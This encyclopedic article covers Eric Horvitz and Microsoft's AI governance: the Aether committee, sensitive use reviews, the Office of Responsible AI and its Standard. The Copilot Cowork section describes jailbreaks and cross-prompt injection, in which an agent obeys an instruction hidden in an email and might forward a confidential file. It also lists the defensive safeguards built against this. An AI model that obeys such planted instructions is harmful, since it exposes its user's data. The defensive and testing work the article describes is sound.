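# Eric Horvitz and Microsoft's Internal AI Governance: the Aether Committee, the Office of Responsible AI and Frontier-Model Policy

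## The founding of the Aether committee, 2016–2018

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's Chief Scientific Officer, chairs the Aether committee, an internal body that advises the company's executives on the ethics and effects of artificial intelligence (AI) but leaves decisions to them. Horvitz and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, founded the committee when companies and governments were starting to publish AI principles but had few ways of acting on them. Several of Microsoft's later governance measures grew out of Aether, including the review of sensitive AI uses and the Office of Responsible AI, the department that now sets the company's AI rules.

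Horvitz trained as a physician and a computer scientist at Stanford University. His 1990 doctoral thesis was about how a reasoning system should act when it lacks the computing power to find the best answer. He had encountered this problem in medicine, according to a 2017 Quartz profile. One of his early programs was meant to help trauma surgeons tell respiratory distress from respiratory failure, and because computers were slow, a program had to judge whether it could reach a decision in time. In 1992, Microsoft bought the medical AI startup he ran with colleagues, according to GeekWire, and he later became head of its research labs outside Asia. He had also spent years getting other researchers to think about the social effects of AI. In 2009, as president of the field's largest association, he co-chaired a meeting on AI ethics at Asilomar, California, where biologists had met in 1975 to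 discuss the modification of DNA. According to Microsoft's biography of him, he also established the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a long-term inquiry at Stanford (which he funded, according to Quartz), and co-founded the Partnership on AI, an industry consortium on good practice whose board he chaired.

### Why Microsoft set it up, and when

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Within days users had it posting hateful messages, and the company withdrew it and apologised. Three months later chief executive Satya Nadella published an essay in *Slate* on how people should design AI. IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* traces Aether directly back to the chatbot through Nadella's essay, and describes Microsoft as having had little internal process for such technology until then.

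That line is a journalist's plausible reconstruction. At the time, Horvitz gave a broader reason. In *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences*, Horvitz (2017) pointed to public argument over AI in high-stakes areas such as transport and criminal justice, and warned that even the systems researchers were most optimistic about could have side effects. He wrote that Aether's job was to work across the company on good practice and "to spot issues and potential abuses of AI before they start".

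The date of the founding is less certain than it should be. On Eric Horvitz's website, under *Aether Committee*, the year is 2016, and Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, a company paper from 2020, agrees. But the same page of Horvitz's website calls 2017 the committee's first year. Another Microsoft page puts the launch in 2017, as did the management scholar Thomas Davenport (2019), in *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?*

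Evidence from the time favours 2017 as the founding year. Trade press reports from a Microsoft event in London that July suggest that the panel did not yet exist. DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft opens AI research lab for general purpose learning systems* says the company was "creating" an advisory panel chaired by Horvitz. CCS Insight's *Microsoft Showcases Its AI Leadership* says Microsoft "will create" a panel that will advise and will write a design guide based on ten principles from Nadella's 2016 essay. A few days later, Horvitz described the panel's formation as a recent announcement.

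Microsoft most likely began its work on responsible AI in 2016 and formed the committee in 2017. Natasha Crampton, who leads the Office of Responsible AI, wrote in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (May 2023) that the company had started on responsible AI "nearly seven years ago". That would be mid-2016, about when Nadella's essay appeared. The accounts that date the committee itself to 2016 all come from 2020 or later.

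Sources also differ on who founded Aether. Nadella (2018), in *Satya Nadella email to employees*, told staff in March 2018 that "Harry and Brad Smith" had established it. Harry is Harry Shum, then head of Microsoft's AI and Research group, and the email does not mention Horvitz. Horvitz's website names Horvitz and Smith but not Shum. Horvitz (2022), in *AI Advances, Responsibilities, and Governance*, put Nadella's sentence on a slide with the two names replaced by a bracketed "we".

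The accounts conflict less than they appear to. Horvitz's new AI lab sat inside Shum's group, and Nadella's email about reorganising the company's engineering teams mentioned Aether immediately after a paragraph on that group, so Nadella may simply have credited the executive who led it. The July 2017 reports already named Horvitz as chair, and Xconomy's *Microsoft Paints Picture of Helpful A.I., Deployed to Benefit Humans*, citing Bloomberg, added that he would report on this directly to Nadella. Davenport, writing independently of both men, also credits Horvitz and Smith. It seems fair to call Horvitz a co-founder, though later accounts omit Shum's part.

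Aether first stood for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". By 2020 Microsoft had added the word "effects", which widened the committee's stated remit beyond ethics to include the consequences of AI.

### The six principles

In January 2018 the company published a short book, Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018), which set out six principles that Microsoft still uses:

- **Fairness:** a system should treat people in similar situations alike.
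- **Reliability and safety:** it should work as intended within known limits, including in unexpected conditions and under attack.
- **Privacy and security:** it should protect personal data from misuse and theft.
- **Inclusiveness:** its designers should allow for a broad range of human needs, including those of people with disabilities.
- **Transparency:** people should be able to understand how it reached a decision that affects them.
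- **Accountability:** the people who design and deploy it should answer for how it operates.

The book treats transparency and accountability as the foundation for the other four. It illustrates why with a lending system that correctly estimates that each applicant in some group has a 70 percent chance of defaulting. A loan officer who takes the figure to mean "bad credit risk" will turn away the whole group, including the roughly 30 percent who would have repaid. The unfairness comes from the officer's misunderstanding of the estimate, so testing the model's accuracy would not catch it.

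It is unclear how much of this Aether wrote, because no public record shows which words came from whom. Microsoft says the committee helped craft the principles, and Horvitz's website claims a part in their "development and refinement". *The Future Computed* does not present Aether as an author. When Smith and Shum (2018) announced the book, they said that they had written the foreword and that their teams had written the rest together. Microsoft's 2020 paper traces the six principles to a set from 2016, before the committee was announced, so Aether probably revised and condensed existing ideas.

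The book presents Aether as one way to apply the principles, which would be effective only if they became part of "ongoing operations." Applying principles was harder than writing them. Jessica Cussins Newman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, counted some 85 sets of AI principles published by companies and governments in the years after 2016, and engineers could do little with most of them.

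### How the committee worked

Aether drew its members from inside the company. Horvitz said in 2017 that it had representatives from every division, and *The Future Computed* describes senior leaders from engineering, research, consulting and legal. By 2020, according to IT Pro, people from sales and the chief economist's office had joined them.

Working groups, each co-chaired by experts in its subject, did most of the detailed work. Microsoft's 2020 paper lists groups on bias and fairness, the intelligibility of AI reasoning, reliability and safety, human-AI interaction, engineering practice, and sensitive uses. The sensitive uses group examined particular products and sales. The groups developed positions and wrote guidance for product teams, and the main committee also discussed the harder cases. If a question remained open, Aether took a summary to the Senior Leadership Team, the executives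 around Nadella, often with several options and an assessment of the drawbacks of each.

Any department could also raise a concern through a channel called Ask AETHER, and the committee wrote up the concerns and sent them to senior management. Newman reported this in *Decision Points in AI Governance*, her 2020 comparison of three attempts to put AI principles into practice, according to Connor Wright's (2020) *Research summary* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Wright counts this channel and the involvement of top executives as the main lesson Newman drew from the case. VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice* also reports that she took Aether to show the need for ethical leadership from the top, but warned that other organisations might not do well to copy it.

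### Whether advice from insiders can bind a company

The weakness of this design was that nobody had to follow Aether's recommendations. IT Pro described the committee as a non-binding body that promoted "fairly vague principles" and could neither make nor enforce policy.

In October 2018, an open letter from people who identified themselves as Microsoft employees urged the company not to bid for JEDI, a contract to build cloud computing for the US Department of Defense. CRN's *Employees To Microsoft* reports that the writers cited Microsoft's own book, *The Future Computed*, to argue that a project like this should go before the company's AI ethics committee. Microsoft replied that it could not verify the letter and that it had already submitted its bid.

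In February 2019, employees wrote a second letter, this one protesting a $479 million contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. They no longer asked for Aether's review. According to Auganix's *Microsoft employees call on company to end $479 million IVAS contract* (2019), they wanted an independent, external ethics board with power to enforce its findings. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, they called the existing process "opaque to Microsoft workers" and too weak to prevent weapons development. Gizmodo added that Aether consisted of top executives, not the independent ombudsmen one might expect.

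Horvitz had answered the charge of weakness before either letter appeared. "I'm happy to say that this committee has teeth," he told a conference at Carnegie Mellon University in April 2018, as GeekWire reported. He said its recommendations went to senior leadership and that the company had given up significant sales as a result. By this argument, access matters more than formal power, because a committee of senior people who report to the chief executive can get a sale stopped without a formal rule giving it that power, while an outside board might never hear of the sale.

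The argument is persuasive, but readers must take much of it on trust, because Horvitz named no customers and Microsoft gave GeekWire only a general statement when asked for details. Newman's study offers somewhat better evidence because it concerns specific matters with money at stake. VentureBeat reports that she found Aether had helped shape internal policy on Department of Defense contracts and had played a part in a decision about facial recognition in a US federal prison. However, Newman drew partly on interviews with company leaders, including Horvitz, so the finding is less independent than the study's Berkeley origin suggests.

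JEDI is the more telling case because the committee's advice could have conflicted with winning a $10 billion contract, which Microsoft did in 2019. According to Wright, the company told critics that its principles did not rule out military work as long as the system was safe, reliable and accountable. Aether never published an objection, though it apparently raised a policy concern at an executive retreat that year. Wright concludes that the committee's true impact was "still to be seen".

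This does not prove that Aether failed, because its members may have agreed that the principles allowed the work. But outsiders cannot tell whether the members agreed or objected and were overruled. This is the main drawback of a purely internal body, and the seniority that gave Aether its influence does not fix it. Microsoft in effect accepted the employees' point about enforcement when it created the Office of Responsible AI in 2019. Crampton described her office to IT Pro as "the governance complement to the advisory function" of Aether. Microsoft did not meet the employees' other demand, for a board outside the company.

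### From advice to technology: media provenance

By 2020 Aether's working groups had also helped to produce Fairlearn, a software tool for finding and reducing bias in a model, and InterpretML, which helps developers see how a model arrives at its outputs. The committee's most far-reaching engineering work came from a special project it started in 2019 on fake video and audio.

Horvitz traces his interest to that year's World Economic Forum in Davos. In a piece excerpted on Microsoft's page about him, he recalls showing several deepfakes (AI-made videos of real people saying things they never said) to the director of a major news organisation, who asked him, "What can we do?" Aether's team judged that software for detecting fakes would fail, according to Horvitz's 2022 slides. A detector looks for traces that a generator leaves behind, and the next generator may not leave them.

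So the team tried instead to certify what is genuine. Under this approach, which engineers call media provenance, a photograph or video carries a certified record of where it came from and how it has been altered since. The goal, described in the slides as "glass-to-glass" authentication, is to cover the whole path from the glass of the camera lens to the glass of the viewer's screen. A viewer can then check whether a clip that bears a broadcaster's name came from that broadcaster. A missing record proves nothing, because plenty of honest footage has none. The scheme therefore becomes more useful as more cameras, editing programs and publishers adopt it.

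Because the project depended on adoption, it could not stay inside Microsoft. Horvitz and three colleagues, Rico Malvar, Paul England and Cédric Fournet, visited the BBC's headquarters in 2019, and the visit led to Project Origin, a collaboration between Microsoft, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the *New York Times*. The software maker Adobe, the chip companies Arm and Intel, and the image-verification firm Truepic later joined Microsoft and the BBC in a wider body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). On 26 January 2022, C2PA released an open technical standard, the basis of what are now called Content Credentials.

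Horvitz's website credits the Aether project with developing core methods for this work, and says C2PA has more than 100 member companies and a surrounding network of over 2,000 organisations. These are Horvitz's own figures, and they count organisations that have signed up, not pictures that reach readers with their record intact. Several companies developed the standard, so Aether deserves only part of the credit. But the camera makers and publishers that adopted it had no obligation to listen to a Microsoft committee, and anyone can read and test the standard, unlike the advice Aether gave to Nadella's executives.

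## Reviews of sensitive uses, from 2017

In 2017, according to Eric Horvitz's website, Aether's working group on sensitive uses proposed criteria for identifying products and sales that needed a closer look before going ahead, and Aether built a review process around those criteria. The Office of Responsible AI has run the process since Aether handed it over in 2019.

### The three criteria

An AI system needs a review if its use or misuse has a significant probability of affecting people in any of three ways. The examples come from Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

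- **Legal status or life opportunities:** the system could change a person's legal position, such as their immigration status, or their access to credit, housing, work or healthcare. One example is a system that sets priorities for access to healthcare.
- **Physical or psychological injury:** the system could cause someone significant harm. One example is a safety alert system in a factory, where a missed warning could injure a worker.
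- **Human rights:** the system could restrict rights such as privacy, free expression or peaceful assembly. One example is image-recognition software on cameras in a public space, which could keep people from gathering there.

Horvitz describes the definition as "remarkably stable" since 2017. GeekWire's report on his April 2018 talk at Carnegie Mellon partly supports this. According to the report, he listed human rights violations, the risk of death or serious injury, and the denial of resources and services among the possible misuses of AI. The first criterion, on denial of services, seems to have broadened since then. An older wording covers only the "denial of consequential services", while the version on Horvitz's website also includes legal status and the terms on which people get a service. A borrower who gets a loan at a worse rate would fall under the newer wording but perhaps not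 the older one.

Because the definition includes misuse, reviewers also have to consider what a customer might foreseeably do with a system beyond its stated purpose.

### How a review works

Microsoft describes the procedure in *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an undated training page that it offers to other organisations as a model.

1. An employee notices that a project meets one of the criteria and reports it through a central tool. This may be a salesperson dealing with a customer or an engineer working on an internal system.
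2. The case goes to the local responsible AI champion, an employee who promotes the company's AI rules in their part of the business. With the Office of Responsible AI and the project team, the champion gathers the facts, assesses how the system would affect individuals and society, and searches past cases for guidance on a similar situation.
3. If there is no precedent, or the case needs more expertise, the champion presents it to a panel of experts from several fields.
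4. The champion and the office then advise the project team. They may let the project go ahead, attach conditions (technical safeguards, staff training or a narrower scope) or advise the team to drop it.

Precedent saves time and keeps decisions consistent, but it helps little with new technology. So in 2025 the Office of Responsible AI started an Emerging Technologies programme, which gives teams early guidance on capabilities that formal policy may not yet cover, such as agents that operate a computer.

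The first step in the review process is the weakest. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) confirms that employees must notify the Office of Responsible AI of sensitive uses, but they first have to recognise them, and a salesperson close to a deal has a reason not to.

Before 2019, cases that Aether could not settle went to the Senior Leadership Team. It is less clear who has the final word now. The training page, which must date from 2019 or later because it mentions the Office of Responsible AI, leaves decisions on "novel, high-impact cases" to the Senior Leadership Team. But it also names Aether's working group as the expert panel, although Horvitz's website says that the office now operates the reviews. Owen Larter of Microsoft gave a third description to a Canadian parliamentary committee. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, he said that a company-wide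 governance team meets to review "whether we can move forward". Most likely the office handles ordinary cases and the Senior Leadership Team still decides the unprecedented ones.

### Face recognition for the police

In a real case described on Microsoft's training page, a law enforcement agency wanted a face-recognition system to supplement its existing identity checks. The agency wanted to use it to check drivers during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee submitted all three uses for review. The champion assessed them with the Office of Responsible AI, the sales team and the customer, and sent them to Aether's working group, which decided each one separately.

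The group would not support using the technology in traffic stops. It judged the use premature because neither the technology nor its safeguards could contain the harm from a mistake. A false match at the roadside could lead to a wrongful arrest, and studies had found that such systems misidentify women and minorities more often. Microsoft explained this to the agency, which dropped the idea.

Microsoft agreed to support both prison uses, but only as a proof of concept. People had to keep appropriate control over the system. The agency had to train the staff who would use it, exchange feedback with Microsoft, and return to Microsoft before extending the system to anything else. The training page contrasts the prison with the "uncontrolled environments" in which police stop drivers. Prison staff also know who the inmates are, so the system has a limited set of faces to tell apart.

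At Stanford University in April 2019, Brad Smith described a similar decision. Microsoft had rejected a California law enforcement agency's request for face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns*. The agency wanted to compare everyone it pulled over with a database of suspects. Smith objected that developers had trained the software mostly on pictures of white men, so officers would wrongly hold more women and minorities for questioning. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns* (2019) reports two other decisions from the same talk. Microsoft had refused to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated not free, and had agreed to supply the technology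 to an American prison. A Microsoft spokesman would not name the customers the company had turned down.

Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that in 2023 Microsoft again mentioned turning down real-time face recognition for a California police department, and called the use "premature". This is probably the same case that the training page and Smith's talk describe. The training page also uses the word "premature", and both it and the talk mention a refusal for roadside use alongside an approval for use in a prison. If so, Microsoft's best-documented refusals are one police request and one case involving a foreign capital.

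In 2018 Horvitz said that Microsoft had given up significant sales on Aether's advice. GeekWire quoted him as saying that sales had been "cut off", which suggests that Microsoft had ended existing contracts. But CIO Dive, in an article it later clarified, described the buyers as potential customers, so Microsoft may only have declined new business. Horvitz also said that in other sales Microsoft had written limits on use into the terms, including a ban on using pattern recognition to recognise faces. This shows how a condition set in review can bind the customer. Horvitz is the only source for both the lost sales and these limits.

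### How many cases, and how they end

Since 2019 the Sensitive Uses team has processed over 1,900 submissions, according to Microsoft's 2026 report. More than 450 of them, about a quarter, came between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30 percent of that year's cases concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, or other kinds of autonomy in office work. Nearly 30 percent were solutions built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those, fewer than 30 cases, were in healthcare and life sciences.

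Over the same twelve months, Microsoft also carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release. In these more routine reviews, an employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and a tool uses the answers to select the requirements that apply. Whether a system needs a sensitive use review depends on what it could do to people, not on whether it uses generative AI. One product can need both kinds of review, so the two totals may overlap.

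Microsoft's account of the 450 cases breaks them down by technology and industry but not by outcome. The company does not appear to publish how many cases it refuses, restricts or approves unchanged. It makes only general statements, for example that it has "at times" advised teams not to proceed.

Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers change most of the proposals they see or hardly any. The rise in submissions is also hard to interpret, because Microsoft may be building more risky products or its employees may have become better at reporting them. A count of refusals would help, but it could understate the reviews' effect. Microsoft might not count the traffic-stop case as a refusal, because the agency withdrew its request. Teams that know the precedents may also never propose a use they expect the reviewers to reject. Outsiders would learn more from knowing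 how many projects went ahead with conditions and whether anyone checked that the customers kept to them.

### Copilot Cowork

Microsoft says more about its own products than about its customers' projects. Copilot Cowork, an agent in the company's Microsoft 365 office software, sends emails or schedules meetings when a user describes the task in ordinary language. Microsoft gave it a sensitive use review because of these agentic capabilities. None of the three criteria mentions agents, and scheduling a meeting rarely threatens anyone's rights, so the company seems to treat a system's ability to act as sufficient reason for review.

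The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. They were concerned about harmful content, errors, and "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. They also identified the risk of cross-prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email, and an agent reads it during a task and obeys it as if it came from the user. This is more serious for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent can do more than give a bad answer. It might, for example, forward a confidential file.

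The product team ran its own tests for these risks and added several safeguards:

- The user must approve any action that sends or changes content, unless the original instructions already gave permission.
- Cowork can reach only the data and functions that the user can already reach.
- It treats outside material with caution and warns the user about suspected injections.
- It refuses to assess an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics.
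- It labels its output as AI-assisted, so that recipients know.

Microsoft released Cowork to an early-access group in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June.

The first safeguard can fail when someone tells Cowork to read the morning's messages and answer each one, because that person may have approved the replies before the agent opens a malicious email. Protection then depends on the limits on access and the injection warnings. Microsoft reports that its tests "showed a higher degree of resistance" to the risks, but it gives no figures and does not say what it compared the results with. It also does not separate what the reviewers demanded from what the team would have built anyway. The case therefore shows what reviewers look for in an agent more clearly than how much their reviews change it.

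The effect on design is easier to see in Copilot Health, which answers users' medical questions and can draw on their health records. Its review identified the risk that users leave out important details. For example, a user who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it before Microsoft opened it to selected American adults in May 2026.

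### Israeli surveillance data on Azure

These reviews take place before Microsoft releases a product or agrees to a sale. In 2025, a dispute over Azure, the company's cloud computing service, raised the question of whether such reviews can govern what customers do afterwards.

In May 2025, after employees and the public raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) said it had examined its work for Israel's defence ministry with the help of an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. On 6 August the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), the newspaper found that the storage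 went back to 2022 and the system captured millions of calls a day. Intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for "elements of" the *Guardian*'s account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

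Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, from June 2026, describes two investigations directed by lawyers, who judged the ministry's conduct against the terms of service. Neither the summary nor Microsoft's public statements of 2025 mention a sensitive use review, the Office of Responsible AI or Aether, though the summary does refer to a separate human rights check before national security contracts. It is not known whether anyone submitted the ministry's work for a sensitive use review. Human rights groups evidently thought the matter concerned the responsible AI programme, because in May 2026 they copied its head, Natasha Crampton, into Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, which asked for the findings.

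The criteria would have covered the case, because mass surveillance of civilians clearly threatens human rights and the definition includes misuse. But reviewers can act only on what someone tells them, and a customer who buys storage does not have to say what it will hold. Microsoft's headquarters may also have known less than its local staff. The Decoder cites a report in the Israeli newspaper *Globes* that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left in 2026.

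Microsoft replies that its promises to customers limit what it can see. Smith wrote that the *Guardian* had sources with information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Neither Microsoft nor Covington looked at the stored data, even during the investigation. This is a fair point, because no hospital or law firm could safely use Microsoft's cloud if the company read customers' files to check on them. IPJC (2026), a faith-based group that published a shareholder proposal on the subject, stresses that journalists found the misuse after Microsoft's own human rights checks had missed it.

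Privacy explains only part of this failure. Microsoft did not need to open a customer's files to find the evidence it cited in September, which came from its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. The May review had also used documents and interviews with dozens of employees, but the reviewers did not have the *Guardian*'s precise allegations to guide their search.

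Rules set before a sale did matter, because the ban on mass surveillance in the terms of service gave Microsoft its grounds for cutting off the services. But Microsoft could enforce the ban only after someone else had detected the breach. Enforcement also may not have ended the surveillance, since the *Guardian*'s sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

Microsoft has since changed some of its procedures. In a November 2025 memo to employees, filed as Microsoft's *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025), Smith announced Trusted Technology Review, a channel through which staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of policy. The June 2026 summary adds stricter checks before national security contracts, a review of how Microsoft manages employees' security clearances in some countries, and more guidance for staff. Microsoft also promises periodic reviews of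 how its policies apply when a project's scope changes or events intervene. That last measure comes closest to addressing the problem, since a project can change long after approval. The summary does not specify how often these reviews will happen or who could stop a project as a result.

In December 2026 two advocacy groups brought another complaint, this time under Dutch privacy law. According to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026), they say a whistleblower's evidence links data at Microsoft's Dutch site to an Israeli government app that Palestinians use.

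## The Office of Responsible AI and the Responsible AI Standard, from 2019

Sensitive use reviews deal with one case at a time, and most Microsoft products never need one. In 2019 Aether, which could only advise, helped the company create the Office of Responsible AI to set rules for all its products. Microsoft (2022) later explained that laws and norms had not caught up with AI, and that developers needed "concrete and actionable guidance" on what the company's six principles meant in practice.

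Besides running the sensitive use reviews, the office gained the authority to write company rules. Its work and staff came partly from Aether, where Natasha Crampton, the lawyer who leads the office, had been lead counsel. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the office advises teams on legal requirements, defines responsibilities across the company and runs the oversight processes. It decides which new policies to write based on changes in the law, problems found in reviews, and incident reports. It then drafts each policy with researchers, engineers and lawyers while an engineering team builds the tools product teams need to comply.

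Aether kept its advisory role. A footnote in the 2025 report describes the committee and its working groups as a source of expertise on the state of the art and emerging trends. But the office has since moved into this area too, through its Emerging Technologies programme.

### Horvitz becomes Chief Scientific Officer

In March 2020 Microsoft made Horvitz, then director of Microsoft Research Labs, its first Chief Scientific Officer. Engadget's *Microsoft appoints its first-ever chief scientific officer* (2020) describes the appointment as part of a reorganisation after a key executive left in February. The executive was evidently Harry Shum, whom Nadella had credited with helping to establish Aether. GeekWire reported that Peter Lee, who ran the company's healthcare business, became head of Microsoft Research at the same time.

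In a LinkedIn post quoted by GeekWire, Horvitz described the job as "cross-company leadership" on scientific developments and on issues where science, technology and society meet. A company spokesperson said he and his organisation would advise on Microsoft's scientific direction, according to *Microsoft taps first chief scientist* in Becker's Hospital Review. A more recent biography, for a Caltech conference, says he leads company-wide initiatives, including strategic work in AI, medicine and the biosciences.

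None of these descriptions gives the Chief Scientific Officer authority to approve, delay or stop a product. A senior scientist whom the chief executive trusts may not need that authority to be heard, and a job announcement may not list every power. Horvitz also remained co-chair of Aether, so by the spring of 2020 he held two posts whose published duties were to lead and advise, while the Office of Responsible AI was in charge of the rules and ran the reviews.

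### What the Standard requires

Microsoft wrote the first version of its rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, in 2019 for internal use. The second version, which the company published in June 2022, has 17 goals grouped under the six AI principles. More than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers, engineers and other specialists wrote it, according to Microsoft's reference guide.

| Principle | Goals | What teams must do |
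|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 5 | Assess the system's impact, report high-impact uses, show that it solves the intended problem, manage its data and keep people in control |
| Transparency | 3 | Help people interpret outputs, publish capabilities and limits, and tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| Fairness | 3 | Limit differences between groups in quality of service and in access to opportunities, and limit demeaning or stereotyped outputs |
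| Reliability and safety | 3 | Define safe operating conditions, plan for failures and monitor the system after release |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Follow the company's existing privacy and security policies |
| Inclusiveness | 1 | Follow the company's accessibility standards |

Every AI system needs an Impact Assessment. The team completes it early, usually while deciding what the product should do, and must get it approved before development starts. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever the team adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release. In Microsoft's template, the team lists the people the system could affect and the possible benefits and harms for each. Microsoft's guide to the template also covers fairness, the maturity of the technology, the complexity of the task and the role of humans.

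People close to the product usually give the approval. The Standard leaves the choice of reviewers to the compliance process of each organisation, probably meaning the division building the system. The Office of Responsible AI supplies the form but does not have to approve every completed copy.

The office becomes involved through a separate goal on "significant adverse impacts". While completing the assessment, the team checks whether the system meets the definition of a Sensitive Use or a Restricted Use, and it must report any Sensitive Use to the office. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that the office defines the restricted uses, updates the list periodically, and typically limits how teams may develop or deploy such systems. Teams must repeat the check at least once a year, which in principle catches a product whose use has changed since it was approved.

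For many of the other goals, a team decides what to measure, sets a threshold for release, tests the system and records the result. For fairness in quality of service, for example, the team identifies groups that the system might serve badly, including groups defined by a combination of factors. It then sets any minimum level of performance for every group and the largest acceptable gap between groups. When Crampton announced version 2, she cited a failure that had influenced the Standard. A 2020 academic study had found that speech recognition systems from several companies, including Microsoft, made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers.

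Missing a threshold does not automatically stop a release. If a system fails its criteria for human oversight, for instance, the team consults the reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". If one group still gets worse service than the target allows, the team must reconsider the design, document any justifiable reasons for the difference and tell customers. This is realistic, because few systems perform equally well for everyone, and publishing a known weakness helps customers avoid it. But since the team proposes its own thresholds, the Standard's strictness depends heavily on how much the reviewers demand.

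### Emotion inference and face recognition

The clearest sign that the Standard could change a product came on the day Microsoft published version 2, when it announced that it would retire some features of Azure Face, its cloud service for analysing faces. These features estimated attributes such as age and gender or supposedly inferred a person's emotional state. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had until June 2023.

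Crampton connected the decision to the goal that a system must be fit for purpose. If evidence shows that a system does not work as intended, the team must stop promoting that use and warn customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system. Crampton wrote that experts did not agree on what "emotions" are, that inferences from faces might not hold across regions and demographic groups, and that the practice raised privacy concerns. More testing could not have solved the lack of an agreed definition, because a developer cannot measure a system's accuracy without knowing what a correct answer is. Despite the withdrawal, Microsoft said it might still use the technology in controlled settings, such as Seeing AI, its app for people who are blind or have low vision.

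Microsoft kept face recognition but restricted who could buy it, requiring customers to apply and describe their intended use. According to the 2025 report, only approved customers still get access, government agencies must meet strict criteria, and Microsoft may ask customers to confirm that the information they gave is still accurate. Similar limits apply to a service that imitates a person's voice.

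General-purpose models have made this kind of control harder because they can acquire abilities that no one intended to sell. In Microsoft's tests, Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model that accepts speech, inferred sensitive attributes from people's voices in 27 percent of prompts, most often personality traits or the speaker's country or region of origin. An instruction telling the model not to do this cut the rate to 0.4 percent. But Microsoft released the model openly, so developers who run their own copy can leave the instruction out. Nor can Microsoft withdraw the ability from downloaded copies by closing a service, as it could with emotion inference in Azure Face.

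### New rules for generative AI

Version 2 works best when a team can list a system's intended uses and test each one. People can use a generative model for far more purposes than a team could list, so in 2023 Microsoft wrote a separate set of internal requirements for generative AI, based on the Standard. Before release, teams must review their risk management plans with experts on the company's responsible AI staff. In 2024 teams submitted more than 1,300 cases, and the company introduced a tool that puts the requirements in one place and lets managers see which teams have met them.

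Much of the testing is automated, with one AI model checking another. A simulator plays a hostile user in conversations with the system under test. An evaluator model then labels the harmful responses, following definitions written by human experts, and the team calculates the share of harmful responses. Staff compare the evaluator's labels with human ones and correct the evaluator where needed.

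This lets Microsoft test at a scale that human reviewers could not manage, but the resulting percentage is only as reliable as the evaluator. In its 2026 report, Microsoft says that its Sociotechnical Alignment Center, which researches how to measure AI risks, found "significant validity gaps" both in common measures of how well systems resist attack and in the use of one model to judge another. These gaps can lead to unreliable conclusions about whether a system is safe.

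Microsoft supplemented the Standard in 2024 and 2025 with guidance on subjects such as memory and agents, and published its Frontier Governance Framework for the most capable models. It also adapted its rules to the European Union's AI Act. For example, it asked engineering teams questions to find existing products that might involve a practice the law prohibits, and it added restricted uses to prevent such practices in future products.

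### The 2026 redesign

By 2026 Microsoft had rebuilt the Standard instead of adding further guidance. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, and they checked the new structure against more than 100 existing and proposed laws.

The new version separates Microsoft's responsibilities as a developer from its responsibilities as a user of other companies' AI. The Developer Chapter covers what Microsoft builds, including custom systems for customers, and sets different requirements for models, for platform services on which customers build their own products, and for finished applications. A safeguard in one layer may be missing from another, since a customer can use a model from Microsoft's platform without the application in which Microsoft tested it.

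The Deployer Chapter, the first of its kind in the Standard, applies when Microsoft uses another company's AI application, internally or in its websites and products. If a department bought such a tool to sort job applications, it would first check whether this was a restricted or sensitive use, and a restricted use could not go ahead. It would then study the developer's documentation, assess the risks of its own use, and record any remaining risk and the reason for proceeding. After launch, it would have to monitor the tool and keep a plan for responding to incidents.

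The Developer Chapter's core requirements apply to everything in a layer, while its scenario requirements apply only in particular circumstances, such as when a system can act as an agent. One set of scenario requirements, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers systems that hold open-ended conversations and remember people between sessions. Teams building these systems must use techniques to prevent human-like behaviour and help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. A companion chatbot would therefore need to meet these rules as well as the core requirements for an application.

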